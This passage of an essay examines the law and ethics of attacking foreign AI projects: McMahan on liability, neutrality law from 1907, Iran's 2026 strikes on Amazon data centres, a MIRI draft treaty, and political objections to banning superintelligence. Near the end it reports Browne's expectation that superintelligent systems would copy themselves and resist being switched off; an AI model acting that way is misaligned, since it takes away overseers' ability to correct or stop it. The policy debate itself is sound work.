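The calculation treats every death alike. In *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan asks whether the people who would die have done anything that makes it permissible to kill them. On McMahan's account, a person is liable to attack if he is responsible for a threat of wrongful harm and attacking him is a necessary and proportionate way to avert it. Killing someone who is liable in this sense does not wrong him.

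People who are not liable keep their right not to be killed. McMahan thinks necessity, meaning the moral argument from the lesser evil, can sometimes override that right. This justification is weaker than liability. The attacker still wrongs these people, owes them compensation, and must save more lives than the attack takes. If the attacker kills them as a means rather than as a side effect, the number saved must be substantially larger.

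Someone can be liable before he has done any harm. McMahan imagines a man who is seriously considering a murder, which raises his intended victim's risk from almost nothing to 10 per cent. If the only chance to stop him is now, there is no good reason for the innocent person to bear that risk. In a preventive war, however, political leaders plan the aggression, while most of those killed are soldiers on their bases, who may know nothing about the plan. If only necessity can justify killing them, the uncertain future harm has to outweigh deaths that are almost certain. McMahan thinks only harms of "near-apocalyptic" size could do so.

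McMahan's distinction also applies to AI, although he was not writing about it. A laboratory director who knowingly exposes everyone to a serious danger resembles the man considering murder, except that she does not want anyone to die. If she honestly and reasonably believes that her system is safe, the case for her liability is weak. A missile would also be more likely to kill guards, cleaners and technicians than the director, and they are in much the same position as the soldiers. Necessity would have to justify their deaths. Extinction might be a large enough harm to do so, but the justification would again depend on how likely extinction was. Disabling the machines without killing anyone would avoid most of this difficulty.

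### Prevention as a pretext

McMahan says that perhaps the most compelling objection to preventive war is that if states accept preventing future aggression as a just cause, any aggressor can claim to be doing it. Other states will then expect such attacks and have more reason to strike first. Claims of prevention therefore tend to make everyone less secure, and he worries especially about long-standing enemies such as India and Pakistan.

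A government that wanted to cripple a rival's economy could easily claim to have secret evidence of a prohibited ASI training run, and the claim would be hard to disprove. Large data centres run banks, hospitals and online shops as well as AI, and outsiders cannot easily tell what a given set of chips is doing. Article XII addresses this by banning pretexts and requiring a public statement and a review. These measures would embarrass a government that acted in bad faith, but they would come too late to prevent the attack.

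### Whether governments would attack

RAND, an American research organisation, has studied how likely such attacks are. Its working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed humans across a broad spectrum of tasks. It finds that, in three scenarios, the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, another version of the study, reaches the same main finding.

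The framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes from the study:

- how the balance of power is likely to shift
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what they would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable

The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to happen quickly and the first country's lead to last. The danger is lower if AI spreads slowly enough for others to catch up.

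The finding about monopolies strengthens the worry about pretexts. A country that already had AGI could attack a competitor's laboratory to keep its lead and claim to be protecting humanity. The attacker might be a worse offender than the competitor if unsafe AI development were a universal offence.

The study's advice also conflicts with MAIM, which depends on projects that rivals can see and damage. The study recommends dispersed, hardened and duplicated data centres, so that an attack would require more resources and achieve less. If governments followed this advice, they would have less reason to strike, but a reckless project would also be harder to stop.

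In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that China or the United States would go to war over the other's data centres. Both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over work that looks harmless. It is unclear whether cyberattacks would succeed, and many leaders still regard artificial superintelligence as science fiction. There is also some precedent for restraint. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues recall, but never attacked it.

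Rendall and colleagues take little comfort from this. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it thought a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly. Even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make both sides quicker to fire in a crisis. The most likely place for such a crisis is Taiwan, which China claims and which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

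Shared danger could also make governments more willing to cooperate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games between rivals. In the model, cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation against the spread of the technology.

Clark sees a dilemma for anyone who tries to warn governments, because a campaign that convinced leaders that ASI anywhere threatens every state could make both a treaty and an attack on a foreign laboratory more likely. Leaders who do not believe in powerful AI have little reason to regulate their own laboratories or attack another country's.

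## Neutral states and the data centres on their soil, from 1907 to 2026

Most states have no frontier AI laboratory and no means of attacking one. An attack could still draw some of them in, because they host the data centres, sell the chips or lie under the flight path. If unsafe AI development counted as a wrong against every state, others might expect these states to help stop it. Current law usually lets them stay out, but this may not protect the data centres on their soil from attack.

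### The rules of 1907

Neutrality is the legal position of a state that takes no part in an armed conflict between other states. *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons*, adopted at The Hague in 1907, codifies its rules for land war and makes neutral territory inviolable. The states at war may not move troops or supply convoys across that territory, recruit there or set up radio stations there to communicate with their forces. The neutral government must prevent these acts. It may use force, and the states at war cannot treat that resistance as a hostile act.

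The convention leaves private business largely unregulated. A neutral state need not stop companies from exporting arms to either side. It also need not stop a belligerent from using telegraph and telephone cables or radio equipment, whether state-owned or private. If it restricts exports or the use of this equipment, it must apply the same restrictions to both sides.

Neutral governments have less freedom than companies. A companion convention, *Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers in Naval War* (1907), forbids them to supply a belligerent with warships, ammunition or other war material. It took effect for the United States in February 1910.

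When a neutral state fails to stop one side in a war from using its territory for military purposes, the other side may claim a right to do so itself. In February 1940 a British destroyer entered Norwegian waters and freed about 300 prisoners from the *Altmark*, a German supply ship that Norway had allowed to pass. Norway protested, and lawyers still disagree about who was right.

The rule on cables is the closest thing in the 1907 law to a rule on cloud computing. On one reading, a neutral state may let a foreign army rent space in a commercial data centre, just as it could let that army send telegrams. But unlike a cable, which only carries messages, a data centre can store intelligence and help select targets, so it looks more like the military installations that the convention forbids.

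Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, notes that an Israeli intelligence unit reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands. Microsoft cut off the unit's access in autumn 2025. Lawyers dispute whether the war in Gaza is a conflict between states, so it is unclear whether the Netherlands had any duties as a neutral state.

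### Qualified neutrality

The 1907 rules were based on the assumption that states could lawfully go to war whenever they chose, so a neutral state had no legal reason to prefer one side. That assumption became hard to defend after 1928, when states including Germany, Italy and Japan renounced war as an instrument of national policy in the Kellogg–Briand Pact. If one side had broken the law by attacking, perhaps other states could help the victim without joining the war, a position lawyers call qualified neutrality.

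The United States took this position before it entered the Second World War. In September 1940 it gave Britain fifty old destroyers and acquired the right to lease bases from Newfoundland to British Guiana. The Lend-Lease Act of March 1941 allowed President Roosevelt to supply arms, and he immediately asked Congress for $7 billion. By the end of that month the British were repairing their ships in American ports, according to *McNair Paper 33 Chapter 4*, an American military study. A government that hands over destroyers plainly breaks the naval rule of 1907, if that rule still applies.

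Jackson (1941), in *Address of Robert H. Jackson, Attorney General of the United States*, argued that neutral states did not have to treat all warring states equally. The American ambassador read the speech for him at a lawyers' conference in Havana that March. Jackson, who later led the American prosecution at Nuremberg, admitted that the Hague rules supported his critics. But he said those rules assumed that no law obliged states to keep the peace, which made all wars equally lawful. In his view, the 1928 Kellogg-Briand Pact had made that assumption false. A state that went to war in breach of the pact could not demand equal treatment, because it "derives no rights from its illegality".

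Jackson compared aggression to a revolt against the international community. He thought other states could help a victim of aggression, just as they may help a legitimate government put down a rebellion. He claimed only a right to do this, and said the pact did not oblige anyone to discriminate against an aggressor.

Jackson also argued that strict impartiality was a recent and unusual idea. In 1625 the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius had written that neutrals should do nothing to strengthen the side with the worse cause. Several Latin American republics offered their ports to the US Navy during the First World War without joining the war, and Britain later armed Finland against the Soviet Union. Jackson quoted a 1918 letter by Elihu Root, a former Secretary of State, who wanted states to accept that any breach of the peace concerned every nation and gave each a right to object. The International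 Court of Justice made a similar point about aggression in its *Barcelona Traction* judgment of 1970.

### The case against it

Critics replied that Jackson had invented the law he needed. In *War, Neutrality and Non-Belligerency*, the American law professor Borchard suggested that Jackson had accepted that traditional law could not justify military aid to only one side. Borchard also described the speech as an attempt to prove that the United States was legally *obliged* to help Britain, which overstated what Jackson had said. Still, the Kellogg–Briand Pact contained no rule on neutrality, and a promise not to start wars does not obviously change the duties of states that stay out of them.

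The pact also named no judge, and Jackson conceded that states had no agreed way to identify an aggressor. A Harvard research group that he cited in support was stricter, and might have required a method that the accused state had accepted beforehand. Jackson answered that communities do rough justice long before they have a court, and that in flagrant cases the facts are clear enough without one. That was a good answer about Germany in 1941, but it would be a poor one about a secret AI project, because governments might disagree about what the computers were doing and whether it was dangerous.

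A neutral state that helps one side also risks being drawn into the war, whether or not the help is lawful. Germany cited American breaches of neutrality when it declared war on the United States in December 1941.

Under the UN Charter of 1945, the Security Council can identify an aggressor and order members to act, and a member cannot use neutrality as an excuse for disobeying. When a veto blocks the Council, governments must judge for themselves who the aggressor is, as US Attorney General Robert Jackson did in 1941. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, 141 members of the General Assembly condemned the invasion, and dozens of states sent weapons to Ukraine. Some lawyers defended the supplies as qualified neutrality, which allows a neutral state to help the victim of aggression, and others as collective self-defence. Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions but refused to let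 Germany pass on Swiss-made ammunition, because it would not favour one side with arms. Qualified neutrality has more support than it had in 1941, but its legal status remains disputed.

Jackson's doctrine would be less useful to someone attacking an AI project than it might appear. Jackson's right to discriminate arose because one side had started an illegal war. Training a model does not start a war, even if states have declared it a universal offence. If a government bombed a foreign laboratory without a valid claim of self-defence or the Security Council's approval, that government would be the one waging an illegal war. Under the doctrine, other states could then send air defences to the laboratory's host country.

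### Staying out in peacetime

These rules apply only once fighting begins between states. A country that refuses to sign an AI treaty is therefore a non-party rather than a neutral in the legal sense, and the treaty creates no duties for it without its consent. It has no duty to be impartial, so it may sell chips to one foreign laboratory and refuse them to another. It still has duties under general international law, including to stop activities on its territory from seriously harming other states and not to knowingly help another state breach its obligations.

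Calling unsafe AI development a universal offence would change neutral states' obligations less than campaigners might hope, because most of the label's consequences are powers, such as prosecuting or complaining, which states may choose not to use. The law of the sea does require all states to cooperate against piracy, but nobody accuses a landlocked country of breaching that duty by sending no patrols.

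When a state seriously breaches a peremptory norm, Article 41 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility requires all other states to cooperate to end the breach by lawful means, and forbids them to recognise or help maintain its results. In 2001 the Commission was unsure whether the duty to cooperate was already established law, but by 2022 it thought so. Since the means must be lawful, Article 41 does not authorise an attack that the UN Charter forbids.

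The duty not to assist can affect ordinary commerce. In July 2024 the International Court of Justice advised that Israel's continued presence in the occupied Palestinian territory was unlawful, and that other states should take steps to prevent trade and investment that help to maintain it. The judges based this on Israel's obligations being owed to all states, and did not rely on Article 41. A campaigner could therefore argue that a duty not to assist follows whenever an obligation is owed to all states, whether or not it is peremptory. That would go well beyond the opinion, because the obligations included respect for self-determination, which is on the Commission's list of peremptory norms.

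Article 41 would not cover unsafe AI development unless a ban on it gained the same rank. A very large and representative majority of states would have to accept both the ban and that it allows no exceptions. A ban modelled on the MIRI agreement would fit that description poorly, since the agreement lets members withdraw and its technical body approve exceptions to the training limits.

Even if the ban were peremptory, Article 41 concerns breaches by states, so a company that built ASI against its government's wishes would not by itself trigger its duties. It is also unclear what refusing recognition would mean. States can refuse to recognise an annexation by leaving it off their maps and declining to deal with its officials, but a trained model is not a claim to territory. The duty not to assist is easier to apply, and would probably prohibit a government from supplying chips or electricity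 to another state's ASI project.

### The narrower choice in the MIRI agreement

The MIRI agreement would give its members much less room to stay neutral. Under Article I, each party must assist other parties' reasonable measures to prevent ASI development in non-party countries, or at least not impede them. A member could decline to take part in an attack but could not shield the target. Article X encourages members to help find dangerous AI work in non-party countries but does not oblige them to.

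This conflicts with the 1907 rules. Suppose that missiles aimed at a laboratory in a country that hasn't signed the agreement have to cross a member's airspace. To remain neutral, the member must try to keep them out, but Article I of the agreement requires it to let reasonable measures proceed. The member has some room to argue that this attack is not "reasonable". But if it lets the missiles through, the country under attack could accuse it of helping the enemy, because that country has not given up its right to impartial treatment.

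A state that stayed outside the agreement would find it harder to get advanced chips. Only parties could own or operate AI chips that might lead to ASI if nobody supervised them. Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to non-parties. They would also control exports of other advanced chips, which the draft defines as those made with 28-nanometre technology or better, including the processors in modern phones. A state may generally refuse to sell to another unless a trade agreement says otherwise, so parties could put this pressure on a country that had done nothing wrong.

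Scher and colleagues present access to chips as a reward for joining. People in non-party countries could still rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet. The commentary on the draft suggests that members could ban this too, and even cut off access to AI models. A government might therefore sign because its hospitals and companies needed the technology, even if it wasn't convinced that ASI was dangerous.

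Taiwan has chip factories, but few governments recognise it as a state, so it would need a special arrangement. It is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound by the ASI agreement and accept inspections in a similar way. A traditionally neutral country might ask for the same terms, but the draft does not include them.

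### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

The first publicly confirmed military attack on a large commercial cloud provider came at the start of the war that followed the American and Israeli attack on Iran of 28 February 2026. Although it had nothing to do with unsafe AI development, it is the best evidence so far of how a state's attack on shared computers affects their other users.

On 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, apparently when a drone hit something nearby. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) gives the date as 2 March. According to The Intercept, Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from putting out the fires.

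Cloud companies divide each region into separate zones so that customers' services can keep running if one fails. The attacks knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, which was more than the usual backup arrangements could handle. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) lists outages at three large Emirati banks, two payment companies, the data company Snowflake and the ride-hailing service Careem. Some affected businesses had hardly any presence in the Middle East and did not know their computing passed through it. Amazon's centres in the Emirates were still not working normally on 11 March.

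Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility. Iranian state television said the aim was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. State media also said the American military was using AI on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations. Nobody has shown publicly that the military was using these particular buildings. Iran also claimed to have hit Microsoft, which Microsoft denied.

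American and Israeli forces also reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March. Six days later Tasnim, a news agency close to the Iranian government, published a list of dozens of sites in the region that it called "Enemy Technology Infrastructure", including Google and Microsoft data centres.

### Whether the host states were still neutral

Iran struck American bases in Bahrain and the Emirates, and Klonowska and Schmitt point out in their Just Security analysis that it also hit targets that were not American military facilities, among them the data centres. Iran might have argued that it was attacking an enemy on neutral ground when it struck the bases, but that argument would not cover the other targets. In their view, hitting those targets undeniably began an armed conflict between Iran and each host state, so the law of war governed the strikes. They leave aside whether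 Iran had any right to use force against those countries.

A neutral state can be drawn into a war because someone else attacks it, but its own conduct still matters. A government that lets foreign forces fight from its territory has a weak claim to impartiality. Allowing an American company to build a commercial data centre is a much smaller step, and may not breach neutrality at all under the 1907 rule on cables.

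Once a host state is in the conflict, it must take feasible steps to protect its own civilians from the effects of attacks. For data centres, this could mean keeping military and civilian computing apart. South Korea has a separate data centre for its armed forces, and Klonowska and Schmitt note that civilian services were unaffected when North Korea attacked that centre in 2017.

Many governments have made separation harder by requiring that certain public data stay within their borders. Abuwasel argues that these rules push cloud companies and state contractors into the same few buildings, which then become attractive targets. A bank that keeps its backups in the same country may lose them along with the originals, and moving its data abroad in an emergency might break the law that requires it to stay.

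### When a data centre is a military target

An object counts as a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Whether a data centre qualifies normally depends on how the armed forces are using it or plan to use it.

A data centre is a lawful target only if that particular building serves the military, for example by storing intelligence or running software that helps to choose targets. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon is not enough. The attacker must establish the military use before it fires, so an attack launched to find out what a data centre does is unlawful. If real doubt remains, the prevailing view is that the attacker must treat the building as civilian.

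Klonowska and Schmitt think it unlikely that the United States kept its most sensitive data in the Gulf centres, because American rules generally require military cloud data to stay in the United States or on military premises. They find it more plausible that someone used the centres to run AI, since nearby computers respond sooner and delays matter in fast-moving operations. They give no verdict on the attacks because so little information is public.

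Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, are less cautious. They call the Iranian strikes likely war crimes because nothing indicates that the centres had a military use. They may be right, but the lack of public evidence is weak support, since neither Amazon nor the Pentagon would be likely to disclose such a use. Iran's own broadcast is more damaging to Iran, because it suggested that Iran attacked without knowing whether the centres had a military use.

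A building that serves both soldiers and civilians can become a target as a whole, but lawyers disagree about how to count damage to the civilian part. The United States and Israel hold that if an attacker cannot hit one part without damaging the rest, the entire building is a military objective, and damage to the civilian servers inside does not weigh against the attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says the attacker must count those servers as civilian damage and look for a more precise method, such as a cyber operation against the military servers alone. The ICRC's view protects the people who share the building much better, though a drone cannot hit only one customer's servers.

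Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that a data centre could be a lawful target while it was training a model for use in military operations, but not merely because it had done so in the past. By the same reasoning, training a civilian company's ASI would not make a data centre a military objective, because the model would contribute nothing to military action, even though it might endanger everyone. The MIRI agreement's Protective Actions are aimed at this kind of data centre.

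### What counts as civilian harm

The law of war applies a narrow definition of harm to what people suffered in the Gulf. An attacker must count foreseeable deaths, injuries and physical damage, including indirect ones. If a strike on a data centre shut down a medical service and patients died, those deaths would count. Inconvenience does not count, and Klonowska and Schmitt give the example of people in Dubai who could not access their bank accounts. That would matter legally only if it led to something like severe hunger.

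These effects are hard to foresee because outsiders rarely know which services run in which building. Moffet and Travers point out that hospitals, water supplies and aid agencies may all depend on the cloud, and want governments to physically separate military and civilian data centres. The ICRC is developing a digital emblem, a marker readable by software that would identify the systems of hospitals and humanitarian organisations. Hickey and colleagues doubt that it would solve the problem of shared buildings.

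The owners have little prospect of making the attacker pay. Abuwasel cites a 1923 arbitration over telegraph cables that the US Navy cut in 1898, during the Spanish-American War. The cables belonged to a company from neutral Britain. The tribunal refused compensation because cutting them was a legitimate act of war and the company's contracts required it to carry Spanish official messages. Abuwasel concludes that claims over the 2026 strikes are very unlikely to succeed. The precedent would be weaker if the centres turned out to have had no military customers, but a company would still need a court that could hear a case against Iran.

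A company might sue the host state instead. Investment treaties often require a government to take reasonable care to protect foreign investors' property, so a small country could be attacked because of a company's data centre and then have to compensate that company. However, Hickey and colleagues warn that exceptions for national security may limit such claims during a war.

The Gulf strikes also cast doubt on an assumption in the MIRI agreement, that governments could shut down offending data centres without much collateral damage. Scher and colleagues chose not to require AI data centres to stand far from cities partly for this reason. The assumption may hold for a switch or a narrow cyber operation, but it did not hold for drones. Under the draft, members must try to keep AI chips apart from other computers, mainly to make inspection easier, and this would spare some banks and shops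 in an attack. But it would also concentrate permitted AI services in the monitored buildings, so an attack would cut off the people who relied on them.

### A training run on neutral soil

In a hypothetical case, a small country has been neutral for generations and has signed no AI agreement. A foreign company rents half of a data centre there for a large training run, and local hospitals and banks use the other half. Another government says the model could become ASI and demands that the host country stop the run.

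In peacetime the host does not have to obey another government's demand to stop a training run. Ignoring the demand would be unwise, though, because the host's duty to prevent serious harm abroad may require it to have the risk assessed and to answer questions about it. The host could defend its decision much more easily if it had licensed the run after an independent review than if it had never asked what the company was doing. It could also stop the run under its own law, though the company might claim compensation. The other government could refuse to sell the host chips.

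Suppose the government making the demand is at war with the company's home country. Neutrality law then applies, and the host must find out what the training run is for. If the company is training an ordinary commercial model, the rule on cables suggests that the work may continue, as long as the other side's companies can rent computers on the same terms. If the home country's army is using the run to build a system that selects targets, the host should stop it. If the host refuses, the other side could claim a limited right to disable those computers. The danger of ASI does not affect either outcome, because the only test under neutrality law is whether the computers serve one side's war.

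The host state would have less choice if a ban on ASI had become a peremptory norm and the company's government was directing the work. The host could then no longer justify supplying the data centre with power by saying that the dispute was between other states. Its refusal to act would still not be an armed attack.

If the other government bombed the building in peacetime anyway, it would start an armed conflict with the host, as Iran did with the Emirates. The host could defend itself and ask other countries for help. The hospitals might lose their records, while the company might already have copied its model to another data centre.

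## Political objections and where governments stand in 2026

A universal offence would need the agreement of most states, and they might refuse for political as well as legal reasons. Some objections concern who would enforce the rule, and others concern how the accusation would affect diplomacy. In the autumn of 2026, many governments called for safety testing, common standards and human control of AI. These measures are well short of a ban, and even further from making unsafe development a crime.

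### Powerful states and weak defendants

African governments have long complained that powerful states use universal jurisdiction against weaker ones. In February 2008 a Spanish judge indicted forty Rwandan army officers, and that summer the African Union accused judges from other continents of abusing the principle against African leaders. African states put the subject on the UN General Assembly's agenda in 2009, and the Assembly's legal committee has debated it ever since without agreeing on the principle's scope.

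The record of universal jurisdiction largely supports these objections. In a 2011 survey, the law professor Máximo Langer counted about a thousand people named in universal-jurisdiction complaints, of whom only 32 had gone to trial. Three-quarters of those tried were Rwandans, former Yugoslavs or Nazis, whom few governments wanted to protect. Officials of powerful states fared much better. Belgium cut back its law in 2003 under American pressure, and in 2007 German prosecutors declined to investigate Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary, over the abuse of prisoners. In November 2013 a Spanish court ordered the arrest of China's former president Jiang Zemin over Tibet. China protested, and Spain's parliament narrowed the law within months. The United States and China, which have the leading AI laboratories, have each seen a smaller country change its law after a case against their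 officials.

Defenders of universal jurisdiction answer that convicting a guilty person is still just even if another guilty person goes free. The people who want these trials also often come from weaker countries. Victims of Hissène Habré, the former dictator of Chad, campaigned for years to have him tried, and in 2016 a special court in Senegal, set up with the African Union's agreement, convicted him.

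That answer is less convincing for AI, where the aim is to prevent a disaster. Prosecuting only some torturers still does some good, but an ASI ban that stopped everyone except the two countries closest to building it would do very little. Campaigners therefore need powerful countries to act first. Miotti proposes "a coalition of strong countries" that would ban superintelligence at home and stop anyone else from building it. In principle this is fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five states keep their nuclear weapons, but the strong countries would still be judging their own compliance. Other countries would have more reason to trust the arrangement if their inspectors could visit American and Chinese data centres.

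### Schmitt on speaking for humanity

In *The Concept of the Political* (1932), the German jurist Carl Schmitt objected that a state claiming to fight for humanity takes a universal word for its own side and denies it to the enemy. The enemy then becomes an outlaw rather than an ordinary opponent with whom the state can make peace. Schmitt expected wars against outlaws to be especially inhuman, because no treatment of them would seem too harsh.

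Schmitt made a similar argument about piracy in 1937. Submarines that were in fact Italian were sinking merchant ships during the Spanish Civil War, and nine states agreed at Nyon in Switzerland to treat the attacks as piracy and hunt down the submarines. Schmitt objected that a pirate acts for private gain without the backing of a state, whereas a submarine crew obeys its government. Calling the attacks piracy turned a conflict between states into a police operation against criminals.

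An AI project that a government supports could also be treated as a universal offence. Its engineers would become enemies of mankind for carrying out national policy, and their government could not stop the work without appearing to admit guilt. Because the feared harm is extinction, almost any measure against them could seem mild by comparison.

Schmitt had his own reasons for disliking international justice. He joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and publicly defended Hitler's political murders the next year. Nazi Germany fought its most murderous war in the name of race, so wars can become just as cruel without appeals to humanity. Neither fact refutes him, and the better reply is that labelling someone a criminal does not remove the law's protection. A defendant has a lawyer, hears the evidence and may be acquitted, as three of the men tried at Nuremberg were. Schmitt's warning therefore has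 most force when a government uses such a label to justify killing people without a trial, as the United States did with the crews of suspected drug boats.

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, suggests another response in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He describes superintelligent systems as threats in their own right, which would make the machine the common enemy. This only partly helps, because a ban works by stopping the people who would build the machine.

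### Whether a ban would fix inequality in place

A ban could also leave the countries that lead in AI permanently ahead. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because it allowed some countries to have the bomb but not others, which the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. Similar worries have come up over AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said in November 2026 that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). She also complained that small states often have no say in rules that affect them, as Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports.

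Poorer countries are also far behind in safety. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said high-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

How much inequality a ban would preserve depends on what it forbids. The MIRI agreement would allow existing large models but normally stop anyone from training new ones, so countries that started late would have to rent or copy models others had made. A ban only on ASI would harm these countries much less, because they could still train models for their hospitals, schools and factories.

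Supporters of a ban can also reply that a country with no chance of winning the race gains little from letting it continue. Without a ban, one country might build ASI and manage to control it. That country would have strong reason to stop others from following, by force if necessary, and the gap between it and them would be far wider than today's. If it failed to control the system, countries that had no part in the decision would suffer the disaster too, without having received any of the benefits.

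Such a country could still reasonably ask for something in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up the bomb, and many of them think the nuclear powers kept that promise poorly. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, participants proposed regional pools of AI chips for countries that cannot afford their own. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a fund to build AI skills and equipment, with an initial target of about $3 billion. Berliner Zeitung notes that the summit's declaration named no donors.

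### How far the experts disagree

Sceptics doubt that states could agree to condemn a danger when experts disagree so widely about its size. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill the human race by the end of the decade, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the company and publicly warned that this could happen.

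Other estimates are far lower. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, forecasters with strong track records gave a median of 0.38 per cent for human extinction from AI by 2100, while AI specialists gave 3 per cent. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers found a median of 5 per cent for an outcome as bad as extinction. These figures predate the break-ins of 2026, which may have changed some minds. Even so, Hubinger's figure is at least 26 times the forecasters', even though it covers a few years and theirs covers most of a century.

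Experts also disagree about timing. In January 2026, Lord Tarassenko told Britain's House of Lords that the computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks superintelligence is a long way off and won't come from language models (Hansard, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, an AI researcher who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, thinks it is much closer. Tarassenko placed the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind between the two.

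One reply is that the low estimates are alarming enough. In a world of 8 billion people, a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction amounts to about 30 million expected deaths. Another peer, Lord Strasburger, said that even a 1 per cent risk would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry. Browne compares AI with the first atomic test in 1945. Some scientists had feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they went ahead only after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. He argues that nobody has made a comparable calculation for ASI, and that leading researchers see no technical means of controlling it.

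The physicists could do that calculation because they understood the relevant reactions. No theory of superintelligence would allow an equivalent calculation, so a government that insisted on one would in practice impose a ban with no foreseeable end. Browne might welcome that, since he signed a 2025 statement supporting a prohibition until scientists agree ASI can be built safely and the public widely consents.

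Governments have sometimes restricted a danger before the science was settled. Lord Clement-Jones gave peers the example of the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. States signed it shortly before researchers published decisive evidence of what was causing the hole over Antarctica. He said every country had signed within two years, but 24 countries signed at first and the last ones joined only in 2009. The protocol is a good precedent for regulating AI under uncertainty but a poor one for a universal offence, because it made companies phase out the chemicals without treating their makers as criminals.

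### Secrecy and the cost to negotiation

The historian Niall Ferguson doubted that a worldwide freeze would work. In *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them* (2023), he gave Yudkowsky's proposal about as much chance as the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American scheme for international control of nuclear research, which the Soviet Union rejected. He also pointed out that the Soviet Union continued its biological weapons research after the convention banning such weapons came into force in 1975. He thought AI would be even harder to stop because companies do most of the work. In 2022 they produced 32 significant machine-learning models, while universities produced three.

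Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives in the Lords, thought a superintelligence project would be much easier to hide than a nuclear programme, which needs enriched uranium and the resources of a state. This is doubtful for now, because the largest training runs need huge data centres, though better algorithms could reduce that need.

The Soviet case is also weak evidence that criminal language causes secrecy. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors and no court, yet the Soviet Union hid its programme. The lack of inspections more likely explains why it succeeded.

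Threats of prosecution can harden a government's position. In March 2009 the ICC issued a warrant for Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, and his government immediately expelled 13 foreign aid organisations. But an indictment doesn't always end talks. Prosecutors announced charges against Slobodan Milošević in May 1999, during the Kosovo war, and he accepted peace terms a week later, though his country was also under heavy bombing.

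The more practical worry is that fear of prosecution would discourage people from reporting accidents. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that the two countries plan a channel for rapid warnings about serious AI incidents. A government would hesitate to send such a warning if it incriminated one of its own laboratories, and the laboratory would hesitate to tell the government. Guterres wants countries to share information about near misses as well, which people are even less likely to volunteer if they fear arrest.

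Aviation offers a partial answer. An American pilot who promptly reports an unintentional breach of safety rules can usually avoid a penalty, although this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. An AI law could protect laboratories that report mistakes quickly and reserve prosecution for people who deliberately pursue prohibited work or hide it. The line between mistakes and deliberate violations would be hard to draw where a laboratory had ignored several warnings.

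### Browne and Miotti on the common interest

Browne spent much of his career on nuclear weapons, and his case for prohibiting ASI starts from how it differs from them. He expects superintelligent systems to improve themselves, copy themselves and resist being switched off, none of which a nuclear weapon can do. He concludes that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control and that would take away every state's sovereignty, so even rival governments should be able to agree on a prohibition. He argues that Britain should first ban the work on its own soil and then assemble a coalition.

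Miotti reaches a similar conclusion but says more about enforcement. He would begin with agreements between pairs of countries, backed by "credible deterrence" and verified through Western control of the chips that large training runs need. He does not want a global regulator. He also rejects the slower "pacing" that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for in September 2026, because reaching superintelligence later would not make it less dangerous. Defenders of pacing would answer that researchers could use the extra time to find a method of control, though this would help only if such a method exists and they find it in time.

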